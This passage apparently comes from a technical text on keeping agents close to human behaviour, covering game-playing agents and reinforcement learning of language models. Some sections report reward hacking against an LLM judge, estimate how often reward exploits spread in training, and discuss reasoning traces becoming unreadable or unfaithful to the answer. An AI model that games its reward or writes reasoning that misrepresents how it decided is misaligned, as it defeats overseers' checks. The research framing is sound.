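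A moderate amount of search made the program stronger and better at predicting human moves. The prior alone predicted the moves of the strongest chess players tested 53.2% of the time. Adding search with c = 2 and 50 simulated continuations raised accuracy to 54.3%, while c = 0.5, which makes the search rely more on expected results, lowered it to 52.4%. In Go, the corresponding figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. At settings that also improved prediction, the program with search won more than 85% of its games against the prior alone.

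The gains in prediction were small, but they were larger for stronger chess players, which supports the explanation that the prior lacks planning. Seeking reward can therefore make an agent's behaviour more human-like, up to a point, because people also seek reward.

### Policy-regularised hedge, step by step

Tree search of this kind doesn't work in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. In the version without conversation, players still need to cooperate, but can signal their intentions only through their moves. Jacob and colleagues designed an algorithm called piKL-hedge (policy-regularised hedge) for this setting. On each turn, it works as follows:

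1. For each player, draw up to 30 of the most likely actions from the imitation prior. An action is a full set of orders for the player's units.
2. Draw one of these candidates for each player from that player's current policy.
3. With a network trained to estimate results, calculate what each player would have scored with each candidate, given the actions drawn for the others. Update each candidate's average score Q.
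4. Recalculate each player's policy from the formula below.
5. Return to step 2 many times, then draw the real action from the average of all the policies calculated.

The formula in step 4 is

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)+\lambda\ln\beta(a)}{\kappa+\lambda}\right)$$

where κ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. At κ = 0, the formula becomes β(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), the same weighting that a KL penalty gives a single agent. The difference is that Q now depends on the other players, whose policies change in every round. The original hedge algorithm has no prior term and weights actions only by their results.

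Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the final policy to the prior is eventually at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so with λ = 0.1 the bound is 10 nats per turn, which is already loose. With λ = 0.001, it is 1,000 nats and restricts almost nothing. In the experiments, the policies matched human play far more closely than the theorem guarantees.

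One piKL-hedge player faced six copies of the prior, so a player of equal strength would average 14.3% of the points. With λ = 0.1, it averaged 21.1% and predicted human orders about as well as the prior did. With λ = 0.001, it averaged 52.7% but predicted them less well. Hedge without the prior term averaged 46.5% and predicted them even less accurately. Compared with no penalty, a weak penalty improved both the player's results and its resemblance to people, perhaps because the algorithm also predicted its opponents better. However, a penalty strong enough to match the prior's accuracy cut the player's share of the points by more than half.

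### Diplomacy against people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same algorithm within self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. They also replaced the single λ with a range of values, so that the agent plans for opponents who follow human habits more or less closely.

Human play only weakly constrains Diplodocus's own actions. The agent chooses them with λ = 0.0001, so a gain of 0.001 in expected score makes an action 22,000 times as likely relative to its probability under the prior. On the first turn it uses λ = 0.01 to make its openings more varied and human. Diplodocus therefore uses the human prior mainly to predict the other players, and much less to restrict its own play.

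Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a total of 200 games with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. An agent trained only against imitations of people came sixth with 23%. DORA, trained by self-play without human data, came 32nd with 13%, although an earlier version had been superhuman in two-player Diplomacy.

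The tournament shows that Diplodocus played at expert level. The standard errors on the leading scores, about 4 percentage points, are too large to show that it was better than the best people or clearly better than the sixth-placed agent. The result for DORA is stronger evidence that self-play alone produces poor partners. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

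### Hanabi with strangers

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see one another's cards but not their own. They give a limited number of hints and try to play each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. A hint can mean different things to different groups of players, so the game is a good test of whether partners understand each other.

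Jacob and colleagues tried KL-regularised search here too. With λ = 10, two copies of the agent averaged 15.2 points, compared with 8.8 for two copies of the imitation prior, and the search predicted human moves about as well as the prior did. The regularised search was especially good at avoiding mistakes that end the game. Without the KL penalty, search scored higher but predicted only 25% of human moves, compared with 64% for the prior.

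These agents played with copies of themselves. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, recruited 56 people to play one game with each of three partners: a human expert, a baseline agent and a new agent called piKL3. The baseline had learned to maximise its score when playing with an imitation of human players. piKL3 had learned with a better model of human players and a KL-style preference for human actions. It also looked ahead during play, because a network can make arbitrarily bad choices in positions unlike those in its training, and simulating a few steps often reveals a disastrous move.

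| Players recruited | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The standard errors in the top row are between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so even piKL3's lead over the human experts is uncertain. In a second test, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the baseline. The difference was suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.097). Hu and colleagues had no budget to test the parts of piKL3 separately, so it is unknown how much the look-ahead helped in unfamiliar positions.

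The baseline's results also show the danger of relying on simulated people. The baseline averaged 23.2 points with the imitation it had trained with, but 16.7 with the people recruited for the first test. Differences in skill may explain part of the gap, but the baseline had probably also learned to exploit the imitation's peculiarities.

Simulated people are nevertheless cheap and make results repeatable. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used them as partners in a public Hanabi contest. They trained these partners on more than 140,000 human games, first by imitation and then by self-play with a KL penalty. In one of their three-player tests, partners trained only by imitation scored zero in 71% of games, and the extra training reduced this to 0.27%. Contestants get only 3,079 human games to learn from.

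With so little data, human-regularised self-play did badly as a partner:

| Two-player method | Average score with the simulated partners |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.0 |
| Best response to an imitation | 19.4 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 12.8 |
| Self-play without human data | 10.2 |
| Imitation alone | 2.1 |

The agent with the KL penalty predicted human moves better than the agent trained with off-belief learning, a method designed for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, but scored eight points fewer. In the three-player game, where Dizdarević and colleagues had no off-belief agent to test, self-play with the penalty averaged 14.0. DeepSeek-R1, a general language model given a description of the human conventions in its prompt, averaged 14.6 over 100 games.

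Thirty minutes of recordings were enough to improve driving, but 1,858 two-player games were not enough for Hanabi. One likely reason is that a driver can benefit from a general style, such as going slower and leaving more room. A Hanabi player has to know what a hint means in a particular position, and a small collection of games covers few positions.

### When other people have to anticipate the agent

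To be safe at a four-way stop, a self-driving car has to follow the convention that human drivers already use. Suppose local drivers let the car on the right go first, but agents trained by self-play have learned to let the car on the left go first. The agents never collide with one another, but when one of them meets a person, both drivers may think it is their turn. Neither convention is safer in itself, so a reward for avoiding collisions among copies gives the agent no reason to prefer the human one. A KL penalty for departing from human driving gives it that reason.

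But the agent has to act like the people it actually meets, not just like people in general. In the Hanabi test, human experts averaged 23.1 points with other experts but only 9.1 with beginners. Both agents scored higher with beginners than the experts did, perhaps because the agents had learned from a more varied group of players. Similarly, a car using a prior learned from driving in one city could behave in ways that mislead people in another.

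Human-like actions can also leave an agent's intentions unclear. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, therefore penalise ambiguity directly. They cite earlier work in which signalling a robot's intentions increased its collaborators' trust and their safety. Their method assumes an observer who is trying to work out which of several policies the agent is following, and adjusts the value of each action:

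$$Q_{\text{legible}}(a)=Q(a)+\alpha\ln P(\text{true policy}\mid a,s)$$

Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely candidate policies. If both would choose an action half the time, seeing it leaves the probability of the true policy at 0.5. If the true policy would choose another action 30% of the time and the alternative only 5%, seeing that action raises the probability to about 0.86. With α = 1, the agent will give up as much as 0.54 in expected reward to take the more informative action.

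In a small grid with three goals, agents trained this way avoided paths that could lead to more than one goal. The observer in these tests was simulated and knew the agent's values, which a real observer would not know. The method needs no human recordings, so its clearest route may be one that no person would take.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game was so unexpected that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, the chance that a person would choose the move was about one in 10,000. The move was excellent, and AlphaGo won the game.

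AlphaGo found the move even though a prior trained on human games guided its search. In the search formula above, the bonus for an untried move grows with the square root of the total number of tries. For a move with a prior probability of one in 10,000 and c = 2, the bonus is 0.0014 after 50 tries but 0.2 after a million. A long search will therefore examine even very unusual moves, and AlphaGo will play one if the results are good enough.

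A strong KL penalty could have prevented the move. Suppose the best conventional move has a prior probability of 0.5 and the reward is the probability of winning. The unusual move becomes as likely as the conventional one only if it raises the probability of winning by λ ln 5,000, or about 8.5λ. With λ = 0.001, an improvement of 0.85 percentage points is enough. With λ = 0.1, the setting at which the Diplomacy agent predicted people as well as its prior did, the move would have to add 85 percentage points, which is possible only in a position that is nearly lost without it.

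A penalty weak enough to allow move 37 will also allow an equally rare but disastrous move if the program mistakenly rates it as highly. This is acceptable in Go, because a mistake loses at most a game and the opponent doesn't need to anticipate the program's moves to stay safe. Jacob and colleagues note that people find the moves of such programs hard to understand even when they can explore the program's analysis interactively. A driver who meets an equally surprising manoeuvre at a junction has perhaps a second to react.

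Behaviour that is rare among people can become common. Go professionals have studied and adopted many moves they first saw programs play. A prior trained on their recent games would give some of these moves a much higher probability, so the same KL penalty would discourage them only slightly.

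## Language-model studies of training beyond human text

A pretrained language model is an imitation prior learned from the writing of millions of people. A KL penalty can keep a model close to this prior during further training, just as it can keep a driving agent close to thirty minutes of recordings. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and fitting by maximum likelihood teaches the model to predict what a writer would put next. The writers range from careful experts to people posting nonsense, so almost every kind of writing has some probability. Reinforcement learning starts from this model, so its first trials are answers that a person might plausibly have written. Researchers disagree about how far the later trials move from there.

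### The penalty in training from human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which designers turn people's preferences into a reward model and then use it to train the language model to produce responses people would prefer. The reward model is reliable only for responses like those people have judged. Designers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting model. SPiRL applies the same penalty to a robot's skills.

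The penalty does not reliably prevent a model from exploiting a faulty reward, as the silent teacher and the theorem on heavy-tailed errors suggest. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge built on another language model, with λ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting. The model had learned to get high scores from the first judge without giving better answers.

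### Why many reasoning recipes dropped it

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so the designer doesn't need a reward model. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples a group of answers to each problem, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. GRPO's standard form includes a KL penalty, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some researchers want to drop the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long reasoning.

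Several 2026 recipes remove the penalty, for different reasons. *TACLer* (2026) does so to "unlock the full potential" of the model. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty to zero because the model has to discover behaviour that its starting version rarely produces, such as answering quickly. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removes it because it requires a second copy of the model, and the two copies didn't fit together in the memory of two graphics processors.

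Most of these recipes still clip each update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction at once. Clipping compares the model with its own recent version, so it slows the drift from human text but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually drift.

ProRL, a 2025 method for unusually long training, keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model. Suppose the penalty's weight λ is 1 and a behaviour with a prior probability of 0.1% earns 1 point more than any other. With a fixed reference, the best policy uses that behaviour 0.27% of the time. If each newly trained model becomes the next reference, the odds grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every round, and after ten rounds the model uses the behaviour about 96% of the time.

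A small penalty weight λ has nearly the same effect as no penalty. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the prior answers correctly 0.1% of the time, the best penalised policy answers correctly about 96% of the time for λ = 0.1 and practically always for λ = 0.001.

A checker that scores only the final answer also does nothing to preserve other habits, such as admitting ignorance. If "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, guessing can only increase the reward. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered in a factual test, while DeepSeek-R1, trained further with reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate than V3 on the questions both attempted, but only modestly accurate on those that V3 had left unanswered and R1 attempted.

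### Success within many attempts

Such training could teach a model new ways to solve problems or make it use its existing ways more reliably. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability s, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model initially solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model rarely solves B even with that many attempts.

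*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models on one attempt, but worse when both were given many attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the starting models overtook the trained ones within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

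Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Programs that have to pass a set of tests are also hard to guess. The evidence that the starting model could already produce the trained model's reasoning is more limited, because it comes from a likelihood comparison that used two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model.

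A KL penalty didn't preserve the starting model's range either. With λ = 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k at every k, so new demonstrations widened the model's range, which training on reward alone had not done.

Newer models show the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting versions on physics and mathematics. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens before answering, most of the change came from how often the trained model finished in time. Problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets, after subtracting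 the reverse cases. When Yang resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, only 3.5%, about five, held up.

### Solutions gained and lost

The revised version of *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared successes question by question, because an average can hide which problems a model has gained and which it has lost. It mainly tested ProRL models with 1.5 billion parameters, sampling 4,096 or 8,192 answers per question for most mathematics questions and between 1,024 and 16,384 for other tasks. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved 2,388. Losses exceeded gains in all eight of the paper's overall comparisons, though sometimes only narrowly, as with 4 losses to 3 gains.

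Results for the first ProRL model on individual tasks varied much more:

| Task | One attempt: start → ProRL | Largest number of attempts | Success by then: start → ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% → 96% | 2,048 | 100% → 100% |
| Colouring graphs with 20 vertices | 0% → 88% | 4,096 | 90% → 100% |
| BoxNet, a planning task | 2% → 10% | 16,384 | 35% → 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% → 28% | 1,024 | 40% → 30% |

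Wu and colleagues also prove that ideal training would not lose solutions, because the best penalised policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. That factor is never below 1, so pass@k can't fall. Real training samples only a few answers and adjusts one network for all questions, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt on another. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of the number of samples, using a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Some correct tokens became less likely with small groups of samples, but none did with very large groups.

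### Why "never seen" is not "impossible"

A language model gives every token a positive probability, so it has some chance of producing any finite text. Testing it with only a few attempts can be misleading. For example, the starting model solved none of the 20-vertex graphs in one or two attempts but solved 90% of them within 4,096.

Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the true chance of success could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. If it is one in 10,000, a test of 8,192 samples will produce no successes 44% of the time, and two such tests of the same model will disagree almost half the time. Some of the 48 gains and 175 losses are therefore probably due to chance. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is evidence that this model's range narrowed.

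The sampling settings used in a test can reduce a solution's probability to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If a solution needs a token with a probability of 1%, and the only alternative has 99%, the sampler discards the rarer token and the solution can't appear however many attempts the model makes. Yue and colleagues ran their own training at a temperature of 1, so training can sample steps that these test settings exclude. They also tested other temperatures.

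A positive probability may be too small to matter in practice. A program that picked 100 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000 would write any given 100-token answer about once in 10^511 tries. Because a language model gives every possible output a positive probability, restricting an agent to the model's support excludes nothing. The prior's range is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

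### Evidence that training can widen the range

ProRL reported that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the starting model had not, with the largest gains where the starting model had struggled. The BoxNet result is consistent with this, since the starting model had not caught up with the trained one even after 16,384 attempts. ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 training steps with 16 samples per problem. Liu and colleagues continued training from that point with 512 samples per problem, and the model improved again.

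Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training Qwen3-14B on mathematics mostly raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, which was not part of the training, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. They explain that training changes which strategies the model prefers, which helps on tasks that need a rewarded strategy and hurts on tasks that need one the training pushed aside.

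They also compared the methods used in 16 answers per question from the model before and after training. After training, the model used fewer methods per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), yet 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the starting model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 of the original answers compared pairs directly, while 11 of the new ones used binary search, a method programmers already know. A method that the starting model uses 10% of the time would be absent from 16 answers about one time in five, so some of these methods were probably not new to the model.

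Other positive results depend on how the designer sets up the training. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models went from no successes to mastery of some hard families of problems when the reward first gave partial credit and later gave credit only for fully correct answers. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that training combined basic skills into new ones only if the model already had the basic skills, and that the resulting advantage lasted to 512 attempts. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen, although sixteen attempts is few by the standards of this dispute.

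### How often training has to see a success

Training can make a rare behaviour more common only after that behaviour has succeeded during training. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, each reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from that group. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes are needed. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew the prior exactly. In the games, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures the player should switch to another tool.

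The researchers then applied GRPO without a KL penalty. When the switch appeared in one in 23 such decisions in the training games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. Success depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. When the researchers gave the rarer switch four to eight times the usual training, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

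In successful runs, the model usually learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine kinds of obstacle at once. In one case, its probability of switching on a particular obstacle rose by 93 percentage points even though it had never tried the alternative tool there during training. An agent can therefore adopt a behaviour in a situation where it never tried it in training, because it learned the general habit in other situations.

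The count may also be useful for judging safety. A standard run has 25,600 groups of four attempts. If the same rule held for a flaw in the reward, an exploit that the starting model produces once in 1,000 attempts would succeed in about 100 groups and would spread in most runs. One it produces once in 100,000 attempts would succeed in about one group and would almost never spread. The rule comes from a toy game and models of at most 85 million parameters, so these figures are only a rough guide.

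### Methods that push exploration outward

Several newer methods aim to make rare but correct answers easier to find. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) look for problems that a model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they pick 20 of these problems, train the model briefly on a teacher's worked solutions, and then return to reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by 9.8 points, partly because of the added demonstrations, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.

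In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) add a hint to some of the training attempts, giving the name of a technique such as "Generating functions". They then train the model to produce the successful answers without the hint. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with eight attempts per problem averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, about the same as one trained with ordinary GRPO and 32 attempts (48.7%).

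Other researchers keep a KL term but change how it constrains the model. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference model, arguing that the usual penalty leaves rare correct answers practically out of reach because it multiplies the prior's own small probabilities. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) reverses the order of the divergence, as the driving studies did, because the reversed order penalises behaviour outside the reference less. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective instead. Its model solved three problems that neither the starting model nor a GRPO-trained one had solved, and both of those models assigned low probability to its solutions.

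In mathematics, a failed trial only produces a wrong answer. For an agent that can send messages or run commands, the same techniques would also make rare harmful actions easier to find. Based on the count from the chest game, a run with four times as many groups could pick up an exploit that is four times rarer.

### A proof with a new construction

Most of the models in this dispute are small, with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so their results provide little evidence about the limits of the strongest systems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's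 *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

Starting from human text therefore does not confine a system to results that people have already produced. The proof does not show how much of the novelty came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a long search after training. It could even be consistent with the findings of Yue and colleagues, if the starting model would have found the construction in an astronomically large number of attempts. But such a loose limit would not help anyone predict what the system will do.

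People can read each step of such a proof, and OpenAI also released a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. A proof made of familiar steps can still be new. If a proof requires 40 choices and a good mathematician would make each one time in ten, that mathematician would complete it on average once in 10^40 attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to a plan for acting in the world, which is much harder for a reader to check. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid however strange its construction, but no comparable tool can confirm that a long series of ordinary-looking actions will do no harm.

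### Whether people can still read the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives people a chance to spot a bad plan. A reward for correct answers does nothing to keep that working readable. DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1 describes this problem in an earlier version, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For R1, the company first trained the model on thousands of curated, readable examples. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

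Later studies found subtler changes in wording. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary GRPO removes unlikely uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of thought. A general reward for randomness made things worse by adding words that did not fit the context, such as "cost" and "fine". The paper's method protects the useful words with a KL term towards a filtered copy of the model's predictions, and it raised average accuracy by 2.66 points over earlier methods. But Yang found in a small experiment that training halved the number of words like "wait" and "actually" per solution, with no change in accuracy on problems that the model finished both before and after training. Having fewer of these words may make a solution easier to read, but it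 also makes it harder to see where the model was unsure.

Response length also changes. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the average response grew from about 1,400 to 5,000 tokens in one 32-billion-parameter model but shrank from about 10,400 to 6,500 in a ProRL model. In both models, the choice of each token became less predictable, while the final answers varied less.

Clear prose can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Tu and colleagues cite work in which models repeated flawed steps, or wrote reasoning that disagreed with their final answer, even as accuracy rose. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, a second model predicts the answer from the question and the written reasoning. A KL penalty towards human text would discourage strange words and sudden changes of language, but it could not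 ensure that the written reasoning led to the answer, because people also write plausible explanations for conclusions they reached in some other way.
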